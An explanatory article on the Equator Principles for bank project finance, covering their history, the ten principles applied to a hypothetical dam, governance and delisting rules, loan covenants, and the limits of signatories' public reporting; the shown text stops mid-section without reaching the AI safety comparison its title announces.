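# The Equator Principles: bank-signed standards without a regulator, and what they predict for AI safety commitments

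## Project finance and the ten Equator Principles

The Equator Principles are ten environmental and social rules for financing large projects such as dams, mines, pipelines and power plants. Commercial banks drew them up in 2003. A bank that signs them commits to lend only to projects that meet them. The bank itself judges whether a project does, and no regulator enforces the rules. They are based largely on the standards of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the arm of the World Bank Group that lends to private companies. Signatories are called Equator Principles Financial Institutions, or EPFIs. Comer (2019), in *Revised Equator Principles may make projects more costly to finance*, counted more than 100 of them in 38 countries. The current version of the rules, EP4, has been in force since 1 October 2020.

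### How project finance works

In project finance, a lender looks mainly to the revenues of a single project, both for repayment and for security. This definition, in the glossary of the Equator Principles (2020), comes from the Basel II banking accord. With an ordinary corporate loan, by contrast, the bank relies on everything the borrowing company earns and owns. The borrower in project finance is usually a company that the project's sponsors have created and that is allowed only to develop, own and operate the installation. The law article *Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?* (2011) notes that sponsors often use such companies to shield themselves from liability. If a power plant is never finished, its lenders usually have a claim on little more than the incomplete plant and contracts for electricity it isn't generating.

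Few banks want to carry that risk alone, so a group of them, called a syndicate, shares the loan. One or more lead arrangers negotiate with the borrower, and one bank may act as environmental agent for the rest. Under EP4, the banks in a deal may exchange environmental and social information, but each must decide independently whether to lend. According to the official Equator Principles website, signatories share a checklist but may not collectively boycott a client, sector or project, for reasons of competition law.

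A lender's power comes mostly from timing. The sponsors need money years before the project earns any, and lenders don't release it as soon as the loan contract is signed. The borrower must first meet a list of conditions. Financial close is the date on which the borrower has met all of them or the lenders have waived any that remain. A bank that wants a proper resettlement plan can make it one of the conditions. The bank has less power after it releases the money, so lenders also write covenants into the contract, which are promises by the borrower that the lenders can enforce later.

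Banks have their own reason to use this leverage. After construction, the loan is repaid mainly from the project's cash flow, so a blockade or court order that stops the turbines also interrupts repayment. But the bank's interest only partly overlaps with the public's, because harm to people who can neither delay a project nor raise its costs does not reduce the cash flow.

### Origin in the campaigns of 2000 to 2003

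In April 2000 the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a US environmental group, began a campaign to get Citigroup, and eventually every lender, to stop financing destructive activities in endangered ecosystems. Citigroup was then the world's largest project finance bank, according to *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign* (Baron and Yurday, 2004). RAN also chose it because the bank depended heavily on its public image, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup, 2000-2004*. The same source links Citigroup indirectly to an oil pipeline that Exxon, Chevron and others were building from Chad to the coast of Cameroon.

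Activists had campaigned against that pipeline in particular. In *Groups Condemn World Bank's Efforts To Greenwash African Pipeline Project*, the US group EDF objected to the more than 300 oil wells planned for southern Chad and to the pipeline's route through largely intact rainforest where indigenous people lived. EDF also said that armed militias had intimidated critics into silence at consultations. The legal scholar Benjamin Richardson, cited in *Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?*, called the campaign against the pipeline "the specific catalyst" of the pressure that produced the Principles.

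In 2002 the IFC and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO invited leading project finance bankers to a meeting in London, where the idea of a common framework emerged, according to *The Equator Principles just turned 15*, an opinion article in Devex. Four banks, ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB, then drafted the text with the IFC (Sevastopulo, 2003, *Banks sign up for responsible lending accord*). Global Policy Forum noted just before the launch that campaigners had targeted all four over their investments. RAN and Citigroup had called a truce by mid-April 2003, and their joint statement, *Citigroup's statement re Rainforest Action Network & the environment* (2003), presented the draft Principles as Citigroup's contribution to industry-wide standards.

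Ten banks from seven countries announced on 4 June 2003 that they had adopted the Equator Principles. The IFC (2003) put their share of the previous year's market for syndicated project loans at about 30 per cent, or US$14.5 billion; IJGlobal's *Drawing the line* put it at more than a third. When EKF became the first export credit agency to join, the IFC listed 21 adopting banks, which together had arranged nearly 80 per cent of the 2003 market. By 2011, more than seventy institutions had adopted the principles (Wright 2011, *Global Banks the Environment and Human Rights*).

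How much of this the campaigns caused is debatable. BankTrack, the NGO network that monitors banks, describes the launch as a direct response to the campaigns, as NGO leaders can be expected to. The Devex article puts more weight on the lenders' own risks, such as credit losses and projects that are never completed. The NGOs' account has some support from a 2006 article by Wright and Rwabizambuga, summarised in *Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?*. It found that banks more exposed to NGO pressure, largely because they had their offices in major Western cities, were more likely to adopt and implement the Principles. Credit risk alone would not produce that pattern, since a project is as likely to fail whether or not its lender has an office in New York or London. But this correlation cannot separate the effect of fear of protest from the effects of other things that large Western banks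 have in common.

### What the Principles cover

EP4 applies in every country and every industry, but only to five kinds of financial product, each with its own entry test.

| Product | When EP4 applies |
|---|---|
| Project finance advisory services (advice on funding a development, possibly by project finance) | The project costs US$10 million or more |
| Project finance | The project costs US$10 million or more |
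| Project-related corporate loans (loans to a company or public body, chiefly for one project) | Most of the loan relates to a project that the client effectively controls; the whole loan and the bank's own share, before it sells any part on, are each at least US$50 million; the loan runs for at least two years |
| Bridge loans (interim loans until long-term finance arrives) | The loan runs for less than two years, and the client intends to replace it with one of the two preceding kinds of loan |
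| Refinancing and acquisition finance for a project | The original financing followed the Principles; the project has not changed materially in scale or scope; it is not yet complete |

The thresholds exist because applying the rules is expensive and because large projects tend to do more harm. But the tests for corporate loans can exclude large sums. The Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles Implementation Note* (2020) gives several examples. The rules cover an US$80 million loan for a solar plant and the substation that connects it to the grid, because the two depend on each other and count as one project. They don't cover a US$1.8 billion loan for three unconnected factories at US$600 million each, because no single factory takes more than half of the money. The rules also exclude loans for general corporate purposes and loans to another financial institution that then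 lends to the project. They exclude project bonds too, even where the same bank is lending to the same project under the Principles.

Within those limits, every revision has widened the scope. The first version covered only project finance above US$50 million. The 2006 revision lowered the threshold to US$10 million, added advisory services, and made the IFC Performance Standards the main yardstick in low- and middle-income countries. It also introduced grievance mechanisms, through which people harmed by a project can complain, and asked borrowers and banks to disclose more. In 2013 the third version, EP3, added bridge loans and project-related corporate loans, estimates of greenhouse gas emissions, and stronger rules on consultation and indigenous peoples.

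The signatories adopted EP4 on 18 November 2019. Barrett, Davies and Green (2019) compare it with EP3 in *Equator Principles Association Adopts Equator Principles 4*: the threshold for corporate loans fell from US$100 million to US$50 million, refinancing and acquisitions came into scope, and the procedure added assessments of climate risk and human rights. EP4 was due to take effect in July 2020, but the pandemic delayed it by three months. EP3 still governs deals for which a client appointed its bank under that version.

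At the November 2023 annual meeting, the chair of the signatories' association told members that it was time to begin reviewing EP4 (Equator Principles, 2023). No fifth version has followed yet. The association, founded in 2010, ceased to exist as a legal entity in 2024, and the signatories now act as a group. They have kept adding non-binding guidance notes to the Equator Principles library, on subjects including biodiversity surveys and, since 2026, data centres.

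### The ten Principles applied to a dam

A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. A project company plans a US$900 million hydroelectric dam in a middle-income country outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The reservoir will flood a valley and displace 3,000 people, including three villages of an indigenous people who hold their land by custom. Six signatory banks are considering a joint loan.

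Principle 1 requires each bank to start by grading the project. Category A is for potential harm that is significant and "diverse, irreversible or unprecedented". Category B is for limited harm that is generally confined to the site, largely reversible and easy to mitigate, and Category C is for little or no harm. The dam is Category A because flooding the valley is irreversible. Category A projects must have a full impact assessment, a grievance mechanism, independent review and independent monitoring. For Category B these apply only "as appropriate", which in practice means as the bank sees fit. A bank that grades a project too low can therefore also avoid the independent review that might have caught the mistake, unless the project is in the sample of deals that signatories must now have reviewed at least every three years.

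The company then has to produce an environmental and social impact assessment (Principle 2). It must cover potential harm to human rights and the physical risks of climate change, which for a dam include reduced river flow over the next thirty years. It must also include proposed measures to reduce the damage and compensate for what remains. If the project will emit more than 100,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, counting emissions from the electricity it buys, the company must also analyse lower-emission alternatives and the risks of a shift to a low-carbon economy. Most dams would stay below that figure, though decaying vegetation in a tropical reservoir could push one above it.

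An assessment needs something to measure against, and Principle 3 supplies it. The law of the host country comes first. Because the dam stands in a poorer country, the company must also meet the eight IFC Performance Standards and the World Bank Group's technical guidelines on environment, health and safety. The eight standards cover:

1. assessment and management of environmental and social risks;
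2. labour and working conditions;
3. resource efficiency and pollution;
4. community health, safety and security;
5. land acquisition and involuntary resettlement;
6. biodiversity;
7. indigenous peoples;
8. cultural heritage.

For this project, the fifth, sixth and seventh standards matter most. The technical guidelines help less because the industry series has volumes on wind, geothermal and thermal power but none on hydropower. The Implementation Note suggests that banks use other material instead, such as that of the World Commission on Dams, and leaves the choice to them. A bank may also accept a "justified deviation" from the standards.

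Principle 4 requires the company to set up a management system and write a management plan that addresses the findings, including those on the resettlement, the construction camps and the fish. Where the plan falls short of the standards, the company and the banks agree on an action plan that lists the gaps and the steps to close them. For example, if the resettlement plan offers cash to farmers who need land, the action plan might require the company to find replacement fields before the water rises.

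Principle 5 covers consultation, which has to start well before the plans are final. The company must give the people in the valley the relevant documents in their own language, tell them about the risks before construction begins, and consider their views when making decisions that affect them directly. Stricter requirements apply to the three indigenous villages. Relocation from customary land is one of four circumstances in which Performance Standard 7 calls for free, prior and informed consent, and a qualified independent consultant must evaluate both the consultation and its outcome.

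Consent here does not require unanimity, and no individual or sub-group has a veto. Suppose two villages agree to move and a third refuses. If the company has negotiated in good faith and documented it, but it is still unclear whether the people as a whole have consented, the bank decides, with the consultant's advice, whether this is a justified deviation and whether the company must do more. Barrett and colleagues trace the clause to a compromise between two options in the draft of EP4. One would have required the company to consult with the goal of reaching consent, and the stricter one would have required it to show that it had obtained consent. The final text borrows from both and leaves doubtful cases to the bank, which has an interest in the loan going ahead.

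Principle 6 requires the company to set up and run a grievance mechanism for residents and workers with complaints about the dam. The mechanism must be free to use, must protect them from retaliation and must not hinder them from going to court.

So far the borrower has supplied nearly all the information. Under Principle 7, an independent consultant, acceptable to the bank and not directly tied to the borrower, therefore reviews the assessment, the plans and the consultation records. The consultant may propose an action plan to bring the dam into compliance or identify a justified deviation, but the bank still decides whether the dam complies.

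If the banks go ahead, Principle 8 requires them to write the company's promises into the loan contract. The company covenants to obey local environmental and social law, to carry out the management and action plans, to report on both at least once a year, and, where appropriate, to eventually dismantle the works under an agreed plan. If the company breaches a covenant, the banks first work with it on a remedy. Only if it misses an agreed deadline do they reserve the right to go further, up to declaring a default. The banks alone decide whether to do so, since EP4 gives the villagers no rights against anyone.

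After financial close, independent monitoring continues for the life of the loan (Principle 9). Either an outside consultant does the monitoring or the company hires external experts to verify its own data. The rule is softer for some public borrowers. If the country's energy ministry had taken out a project-related corporate loan to build the same dam, the banks could have chosen to monitor it with their own staff.

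Under Principle 10, the company publishes at least a summary of the impact assessment online and, if the dam emits more than 100,000 tonnes a year, reports the dam's emissions annually. Each bank also reports annually on its deals, mostly as totals by category, sector and region, and names the dam only if the company agrees.

If the company had first taken an eighteen-month bridge loan to pay for the project's engineering studies, with no harm expected in that time, the lender would have needed little more than two statements from it at that stage. The company would have had to say that it would carry out an assessment and that it intended to follow the Principles when it came back for long-term financing.

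### The same dam in a Designated Country

If the dam were in Chile, it would be in a Designated Country, one whose own laws are presumed to protect people and nature adequately. A country qualifies if it belongs to the OECD and appears on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. The signatories do not assess for themselves how well its laws work. On 1 March 2026 there were 35 Designated Countries, including the United States, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica.

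Under EP3, a project that complied with the law of a Designated Country automatically counted as meeting Principles 2, 4, 5 and 6, so a Chilean permit for the dam would have satisfied the requirements for an assessment, a management plan, consultation and a grievance mechanism. EP4 removed this exemption. The Implementation Note attributes the change to stakeholders' concerns about projects in Designated Countries, the best known of which was the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States. The banks must now check the dam against each Principle whichever country it is in, and Barrett and colleagues warn that the required steps may fit poorly with how developers in rich countries usually work.

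The requirements under Principle 3 still differ. In Chile the company has to satisfy Chilean law, and the banks consider whether the project has specific risks that the law does not cover. They may then use the IFC Performance Standards as guidance. The Implementation Note gives large-scale resettlement as an example of such a risk, so a careful bank would probably hold the company to Performance Standard 5 anyway, but a less careful one could conclude that Chilean expropriation law was enough and still be in compliance.

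The difference nearly disappears for the indigenous villages. In every country, the independent consultant must compare the consultation and its outcome with the seventh Performance Standard. Barrett and colleagues take this to mean that projects in Designated Countries now have to satisfy that standard. EP4's wording is a little weaker, since it requires an evaluation against the standard and the bank can still accept a justified deviation, in Chile as elsewhere.

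### The revision of the IFC's standards

In poorer countries, the signatories apply the IFC's Performance Standards, which they do not control. The current standards date from January 2012, and the IFC is rewriting them for the first time since then. EP4 refers to the standards applicable at the time, so a new edition would presumably bind the banks' future borrowers without a vote by the signatories. The effects could be wide. By the IFC's own estimate in *ESG Policies and Standards*, investments worth US$4.5 trillion in emerging markets followed its standards, or principles inspired by them, within a decade, though that figure covers far more than project loans by EPFIs.

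The IFC (2025) planned a phase of dialogue until early 2026 and then a public consultation from April 2026 to March 2028, but the work is running late. In slides for an April 2026 meeting with civil society organisations, the IFC (2026) set aside April to September for internal drafting. In mid-August the Bank Information Center, which monitors the World Bank, reported in *What should IFC prioritize in its updated Sustainability Framework?* that IFC staff were still preparing the first draft. If the public consultation still takes the planned two years, it will end in the autumn of 2028 at the earliest.

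Civil society groups have asked the IFC for a separate climate standard, emissions accounts that include a project's supply chain and customers, stronger rules on indigenous consent, and areas where no projects are allowed. The Bank Information Center also wants the new framework to define what the IFC can do when a client breaks the rules, because it found significant gaps between policy and practice in the projects it has monitored.

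## What a signature commits a bank to and who can enforce it

The commitment is firm on paper. The Equator Principles Association's *Governance Rules* (2022) make adoption voluntary, but require a bank that has adopted the Principles to "take all appropriate steps to implement and comply" with them. The bank must write internal policies for this purpose and refuse a project loan to any client that will not or cannot comply.

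Whether anyone can hold the bank to its commitment depends on who is complaining. The signature creates obligations among the banks and the loan contract creates them for the borrower, but people who live near the project are party to neither.

| Relation | What the promise covers | Who can act on a breach | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank to its fellow signatories | Applying the Principles, reporting every year, paying the annual fee | The signatories' own governing bodies | Removal from the list; under the 2022 rules, only for missing reports or unpaid fees |
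| Borrower to the lending banks | The covenants in the loan contract | The lending banks | A deadline for putting things right, then a stop to further payments, immediate repayment or seizure of the security |
| Bank to the people a project affects | Nothing that they can enforce under the Principles | Nobody | None under the Principles |

### Obligations between the banks

Under the 2022 rules, a bank joined by signing an Adoption Agreement, in which it contractually committed to follow the Governance Rules. It also waived any right to sue other signatories over what they did or failed to do as members, except in cases of fraud. Suppose one bank turns down the hypothetical dam because the resettlement plan is too weak, and a second signatory accepts the plan and makes the loan. Absent fraud, the first bank cannot sue the second, even though it has lost business to a competitor that may have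 broken their common rules.

The remaining sanction was removal from the list of signatories, known as delisting. Under the rules, a bank could be delisted for failing to file its annual report or pay its annual fee, but not for lending to a project that violated the Principles. The rules also stated that the Association, its Steering Committee and its chair had neither the authority nor the capacity to respond to outsiders' concerns about particular projects or about how a bank applied the Principles.

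Delisting goes back to the first governance rules, which the signatories adopted on 1 July 2010. The steps for a missing report are the same in the December 2020 edition from the Equator Principles Association (2020) and in the 2022 edition. For a bank whose report is due on 30 April, they run as follows:

1. If the report is still missing a month later, at the end of May, the secretariat sends the bank's representatives a written reminder.
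2. At the end of June it sends a final reminder, with copies to the bank's chief executive and the Steering Committee, and warns that the bank may be delisted.
3. At the end of August it delists the bank without further notice. A bank that has received more than one final reminder in the previous three calendar years loses its place a month earlier.

A bank that doesn't pay its fee gets three reminders and loses its membership six months after the invoice date. A delisted bank can return by repeating the adoption process, and the rules set no waiting period.

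In *New rules for Equator Principles, but no new commitments from banks* (2010), BankTrack welcomed the idea of delisting but objected to the two grounds for it. It wanted admission and removal to be based on how a bank had applied the Principles in actual deals. It also asked for stronger peer review and a formal way for communities' complaints to trigger one. Without these changes, it argued, the group could not deal with free riders, banks that benefit from a signatory's reputation without doing what they signed up to do. Michelle Chan of Friends of the Earth US, quoted in the same statement, thought the banks' lawyers had prevailed with their concerns about liability. The waivers in the later editions fit her reading. According to a summary on JD Supra, when the signatories adopted EP4, they left members' accountability and the handling of grievances under the Governance Rules as future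 priorities.

EP4 has ten Principles and no procedure for expelling a signatory. A hoax press release of May 2019, The Yes Men's *Equator Principles 4 Released* (2019), described a "Principle 11" under which signatories would lose their membership after three strikes. It listed three Japanese banks as already expelled over coal plants in Vietnam and Indonesia. The Yes Men, an activist group, have acknowledged the release as theirs.

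### Governance since 2024

The 2010 Association was an unincorporated association of its member institutions. According to Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*, a new legal structure replaced it on 1 January 2024, and a company, Equator Principles Limited, now legally represents the Principles and signs contracts for them. In its activity report for 2022, the group attributed the planned changes to its growth, which called for more professional management.

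The signatories still elect a Steering Committee from among themselves to run the group. Under the 2022 rules, the committee had at least eight members, with five seats for regional representatives. Members served two-year terms and normally had to step down for a year after two in a row. Candidates needed at least two loans or advisory deals under the Principles in the previous two years. Every seat belonged to a signatory, so borrowers, NGOs and affected communities had no vote.

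A material change to the Principles required two-thirds of the votes cast, and more than half of the signatories had to take part. If turnout was just over half, about a third of the signatories could rewrite the Principles. The rules kept each bank's vote confidential, so outsiders cannot tell which banks supported or opposed a stricter text.

A chief executive, a technical adviser and a small secretariat handle the daily work. Four part-time staff share the secretariat's 2.5 full-time posts, and the post of chief executive has existed only since May 2023. Each signatory pays an annual fee of £7,500 in 2026. The Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting* page lists 126 signatories, so annual fees come to at most £945,000, not including application fees from new members. An office of this size can chase late reports, but it could hardly examine the lending decisions of 126 institutions.

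The new structure came with new membership rules, the Signatory Rules. Four large US banks left afterwards, according to Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group*. The rules are not among the 25 documents in the Equator Principles' public library, but other pages on the official website reveal parts of them. A bank meets its reporting commitment if it submits its report in accordance with the rules and the report has the minimum content that EP4 requires. The office does not verify the report or the bank's application of the Principles. The website's table of past signatories has a column for the "category" of delisting, which suggests that the rules distinguish between kinds of departure. None of these pages mentions a penalty for financing a bad project.

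### Probation and the Independent Review

Joining has become harder. Under the 2022 rules, the secretariat checked an applicant's paperwork, and the chair then signed the agreement unless someone had identified a concern. Now the Steering Committee approves applications, which it considers once a quarter, and the process can take several months, according to Equator Principles' *Becoming a Signatory*. A bank normally has to apply for its whole corporate group. It may also have to prove, for example with industry league tables, that it finances the kinds of project the Principles cover.

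An approved bank becomes a Probationary Signatory for around 18 months. To become a Full Signatory, it must complete the training, show efforts to improve its internal procedures, submit a full report, undergo an Independent Review and pay its fees. Full Signatories can vote on key developments and sit on the Steering Committee. A probationary bank already appears on the public list, and its first-year report may omit the number of deals and the project names. Commerzbank described only its procedures in its first report, covering April to December 2025.

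Senegal's national bank for economic development, BNDE, became a signatory on 25 June 2024 (Equator Principles, 2024). A probation of the usual length would have lasted until about December 2025. From its first day as a signatory, BNDE appeared on the same public list as banks that had been applying the Principles for twenty years.

According to the Equator Principles, the Independent Review checks, on a sample of deals, whether the bank's procedures, roles and responsibilities fulfil what each of the ten Principles requires of it. This is separate from the consultant's review of a single project under Principle 7. At Commerzbank, for example, an internal Equator Principles office must approve every deal outside Category C before the bank signs the financing agreement. A reviewer could check ten loan files for that approval and the basis for it. The description does not require the reviewer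 to visit a project or speak to the people living there.

Full Signatories must repeat the review at least once every three years and include a summary in that year's implementation report. This duty is recent. The 2022 rules listed only three continuing requirements for members: staying active in the relevant kinds of finance, reporting and paying the fee.

The review partly meets BankTrack's 2010 request, since someone now has to look at how a bank handled actual deals. How much it can reveal depends on the reviewer, and the official descriptions do not specify who may do the work or how independent of the bank that person must be. The review also covers only a sample of deals, so it can miss a bad one. Its stated purpose is to improve consistency and show each bank where it could do better, and the published conditions for full status require a review but set no minimum result. A bank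 with poor results would probably face questions from the office, particularly during probation, but the published descriptions set no sanction for poor results.

### The competition-law clause

Competition law limits what signatories can do together about a project, even when they agree that it is bad. If the six banks considering the dam agreed not to finance it, authorities may treat the agreement as an illegal boycott, because competitors would be jointly refusing to serve a customer. Under the 2022 rules, signatories were therefore told not to exchange competitively sensitive information, coordinate their commercial strategies or decide prices together. They were also warned not to use the Principles as a cover for fixing prices, dividing up markets or excluding competitors.

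Under the more explicit current clause, each bank must decide independently how it applies the Principles and on what terms it lends, and nobody may propose or even contemplate a collective boycott of a client, sector or project. Under the same statement, each bank should consider that any project or client can comply, given "sufficient willingness and time".

The banks may still reach the same decision separately, and if all six find the resettlement plan inadequate, the company gets no loan from any of them. But no bank can count on the others to refuse, and each knows that its refusal may pass the fees to a competitor. The signatories also can't agree as a group to stop financing a whole sector, such as coal power, although any one of them can adopt that policy for itself. The Principles therefore work by setting conditions. They are of little use to someone who believes that a particular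 dam should not exist in any form, because under them the right assessment, plans and consultation could make it acceptable.

### Covenants as the enforceable part

The borrower's promises have legal force because they are in the loan contract. The Equator Principles' *Guidance for EPFIs on Incorporating Environmental and Social Considerations into Loan Documentation* (2014) provides model clauses for such contracts. It dates from the time of EP3, and a new edition for EP4 followed in 2020. Although the guidance does not bind the banks, the model clauses show how much control lenders can have if they want it.

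The banks can make the first payment depend on certified permits, an action plan and an independent consultant's report confirming that the management plan for the construction phase is working. For sensitive projects, they can also attach conditions to every later payment. The dam company would then have to certify each time that its management plan complied with the agreed requirements, and report which measures in the action plan it had completed. If it had not found replacement fields for the farmers by the end of the first year, as promised, the banks could withhold the next payment.

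Lenders get another chance to enforce the standards at completion, when the project has passed technical and financial tests and is ready to operate. In a typical project loan, the sponsors are no longer liable for the debt after this point, and the lenders can recover it only from the project. Under the model clauses, completion also requires the consultant to confirm that the company has fully implemented its environmental and social plans. An unfinished resettlement could therefore keep the dam's sponsors liable for longer. This may be a more useful threat than default, because the delay burdens the sponsors while the lenders keep their extra protection.

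The banks can also reserve the right to inspect the site and the company's books and to speak directly to the independent consultant. Under the model clauses, breaking an environmental or social covenant is an event of default, and so is giving the banks materially misleading information on these matters. The banks may then cancel any part of the loan they have not yet paid out, demand immediate repayment of the rest, or enforce their security, which usually means taking control of the project's assets.

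EP4 is slightly tougher here than EP3. Under EP3, banks promised to bring a project back into compliance only "to the extent feasible", and the text did not mention default. EP4 dropped that qualification and names default as a possible remedy. However, the borrower promises to comply only "in all material respects", and the banks use the remedies only as they consider appropriate. BNP Paribas reports in its *Equator Principles Implementation Report 2025* that it puts covenants into its contracts and that lenders appoint an independent consultant for the life of the loan in the most sensitive cases. The report describes the bank's general practice and does not show how often a breach has led to a default.

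Covenants also last no longer than the loan. When a signatory refinances a project that is still under construction, it must take reasonable measures to carry the existing environmental and social obligations into the new contract. EP4 does not apply to refinancing after the project is complete. The owner of a finished dam could therefore replace the original loan with one that has no covenants about the resettled villages, even from a signatory, unless that bank's own policies required them.

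### What affected people can do

The Equator Principles end with a disclaimer that they "do not create any rights in, or liability to, any person, public or private". The 2022 rules add that adopting the Principles does not create a duty of care from a signatory to any stakeholder. Villagers affected by a project keep the rights they already have under their country's law, such as a right to compensation for expropriated land, but the banks' signatures give them no additional ones.

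The villagers are not parties to the loan contract either. If the company breaks its covenant to find replacement fields, the farmers suffer the loss, but only the banks can act on the breach. The banks may extend the deadline or waive the requirement, and the Principles give the farmers no way to challenge that decision.

People with a complaint about a project can take it to the company through its grievance mechanism or write to the bank. If they write to the Office of the Equator Principles instead, it will put them in touch with the bank. The Steering Committee of the Equator Principles (2024) told BankTrack in a letter that the office's role is to facilitate the "initial correspondence" between the two sides. The committee considers that the banks' commitments and the project-level mechanisms satisfy the group's human rights obligations, but NGOs have called for a central complaint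 procedure.

Complaints can also be made outside the Principles. Governments that follow the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises maintain national contact points, which hear complaints about companies and offer mediation. The environmental group Market Forces brought a complaint to one against Mizuho, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mitsubishi UFJ over a planned coal-fired power plant in Vietnam. The contact point accepted the case in February 2020, according to the OECD's *Market Forces & Mizuho Financial Group,Inc., Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation*. Mediation ended without agreement on the issues themselves, but the two sides agreed that the banks would carry out suitable due diligence in accordance with the Equator Principles, as the banks had already promised when they signed.

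### Whether lenders make effective regulators

Since no public authority enforces the Principles, the banks have to act as regulators of their borrowers. Sarro's law article *Do Lenders Make Effective Regulators?* examines how well they can do this, and its account of project finance gives a reason to rely on them. Someone with a claim against the project may be able to pursue only the sponsors' separate company, whose assets are already pledged to the banks. Lenders have more leverage because they can make the loan conditional on promises to local people. They also have access to the site, the books and the consultant, which a poorly funded environment ministry may lack.

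The same account explains why lenders may hesitate to use this power, since a half-built dam is poor security. Unlike a public regulator that stops work on a dam, a bank that declares a default may lose a good deal of its own money, and the loss grows with every instalment it has paid. Its threats are therefore weaker after financial close, when most of the harm to the valley happens.

A lender also needs a reason to insist on conditions that cost its client money. Where the harm does not threaten repayment, the main reason left is reputation, and Wright and Rwabizambuga's finding about banks exposed to NGO pressure suggests that reputation does influence banks. If so, how well a bank supervises a project depends partly on who is watching the bank. A dam with an international campaign against it will probably get close attention from its lenders, but a similar dam that no campaigner has heard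 of may get much less, even under an identical contract.

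## What banks report and what stays undisclosed

Outsiders who want to follow how a bank lends to projects depend largely on what the bank publishes. A bank's report can disclose activity, for example that the bank lent to four dams last year. It can also disclose conduct, meaning how the bank applied the rules to those loans. For example, the bank might report that it sent back one resettlement plan as too weak and later withheld a payment because the company had not found fields for the displaced farmers. Finally, a report can prove conduct by including evidence that readers can check without trusting the bank, such as the consultant's findings or an outside auditor's opinion on the loan files.

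The Equator Principles require banks to report a fair amount about their activity under the Principles but little about how well they follow them. The closest thing to proof of compliance is the summary of the Independent Review that Full Signatories publish every three years.

### What Principle 10 and Annex B require

Under Principle 10, each bank reports publicly at least once a year on the deals that reached financial close and on its "implementation processes and experience". Annex B sets the minimum content. The bank counts project finance loans and project-related corporate loans separately and breaks each total down by category, then within each category by sector, by region, by whether the country is a Designated Country, and by whether an independent review took place. There are only five sectors and three regions, so the hypothetical dam would add one to the count for "Power" and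 one to the count for, say, "Americas".

The requirements for other products are lighter. The bank reports only totals by sector and region for advisory work, and it doesn't have to give a category for refinancings and acquisitions. It doesn't have to report any data on bridge loans, so the dam's first eighteen months of finance would not appear in the figures.

On implementation, the bank describes who reviews deals, how reviewers, business lines and senior management divide the work, and how the Principles fit into its credit policy. BNP Paribas' *Reporting on Equator Principles Implementation 2025* is a typical example. The business line uses an in-house tool to propose a category, a functionally independent team can challenge it, and the credit committee discusses every Category A project with specialists present. This account explains how the bank reviews deals, but not what happened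 to any particular deal.

Banks must report project names for project finance and are encouraged to do so for corporate loans. The requirement applies only if the client consents, local law allows publication, and naming the project would not expose the bank to additional liability in certain jurisdictions. The bank then sends the secretariat the project's name, sector, host country and year of financial close. It doesn't have to publish the names in its own report.

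| What a report can do | What Annex B requires | What Annex B does not require |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose activity | Numbers of deals; names of project finance deals, if the client consents | Loan amounts; the category of each named project; bridge loans |
| Disclose conduct | A description of staff, roles and procedures | Projects refused; deviations accepted; breaches found; action plans missed; payments withheld |
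| Prove conduct | Nothing | Consultants' findings; an outside audit |

A deal has to appear only in the report for the year of its financial close. Most of the dam's harm would come later, during construction and flooding, and the monitoring reports from those years go to the lenders, which don't publish them. According to DNB's *Equator Principles report 2025*, the Norwegian bank reassesses compliance with the Principles in its annual review of each loan and reports the result to the body that approves credit. DNB could presumably add up those results and publish the number of loans in breach without naming any client.

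A few banks volunteer more. Intesa Sanpaolo's *Projects assessed according to the Equator Principles* lists 30 loans for 2023 and adds that the Italian bank declined no projects that year. The absence of refusals could mean that every client accepted the bank's conditions, that weak projects dropped out before anyone counted them as applications, or that the bank was lenient. A refusal count would be more informative if the bank also reported how many projects it had made clients change.

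### What four reports reveal

Equator Principles' *Société Générale (2024)* is among the fuller reports. It states that the French bank closed 67 project finance deals in 2024: ten in Category A, 53 in Category B and four in Category C. It names 54 of the deals and withholds the names of the other 13.

The bank gives a sector for both its project totals and the projects it names, so subtraction shows what kinds of projects it didn't name. These were three of its 47 power projects, two infrastructure projects and eight of the 13 projects in "Others", a group that includes factories and petrochemical plants. A reader who relied on the named projects would therefore overestimate the share of solar and wind farms in the bank's lending and underestimate the share of factories.

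The list gives no category for any project, but readers can work some out. The bank's only mining deal and both of its oil and gas deals were in Category A. These three must be the Centinela concentrator in Chile, the Hanseatic Energy Hub in Germany and "Project Bolt" in Mexico. The bank had only two Category A deals in the Americas, and the Chilean and Mexican projects account for both, so none of its 29 named projects in the United States, including the offshore wind farm Empire Wind 1, was in Category A. The same method cannot identify the other seven Category A projects, some of which may be among the 13 that the bank withheld.

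Some of the project names reveal very little, since Annex B allows banks to use the name in the loan agreement. The list includes "Project Whale", "Project Zero" and "Jaguar", each located only in "United States", so someone living next to Project Whale would have trouble recognising it. Readers also can't tell which 12 of the 53 Category B deals had no independent review, or why.

*Equator Principles Deals*, published by the South African bank Nedbank, covers ten deals in 2023 but leaves the list of project names blank, citing non-disclosure agreements. The three Category A deals were two mines and an infrastructure project, and the seven Category B deals were renewable power plants. All ten had an independent review, and all were in Europe, the Middle East or Africa, outside the Designated Countries. The report also gives the deals' total value, US$911 million, which Annex B does not require.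 People living near one of the mines could not learn from the report that Nedbank had financed it.

HSBC's *Equator Principles* reports 49 deals for 2025, with 14 in Category A, 32 in Category B and three in Category C. Equator Principles' *HSBC Holdings plc (2025)* lists 43 of them as project finance, so the other six were presumably corporate loans or refinancings. BNP Paribas put only one of its 69 deals in Category A that year.

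HSBC may have financed more dangerous projects than BNP Paribas, or it may have graded similar projects more strictly, which would have subjected them to closer review. Readers can't tell which from the published totals, because neither bank has to give the reasons for its gradings. BNP Paribas also has an internal grade, B+, for the riskier projects in Category B. About 30 per cent of its Category B projects received this grade, and the bank says that they should strive to meet the requirements for Category A.

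The most informative of the four reports comes from UK Export Finance, a government department that supports British exporters with loans and guarantees. *UKEF's implementation of the Equator Principles* (2025) names all seven deals the department closed in 2024, including five corporate loans for which Annex B only encourages names. It also gives each project's category and country and whether it had an independent review.

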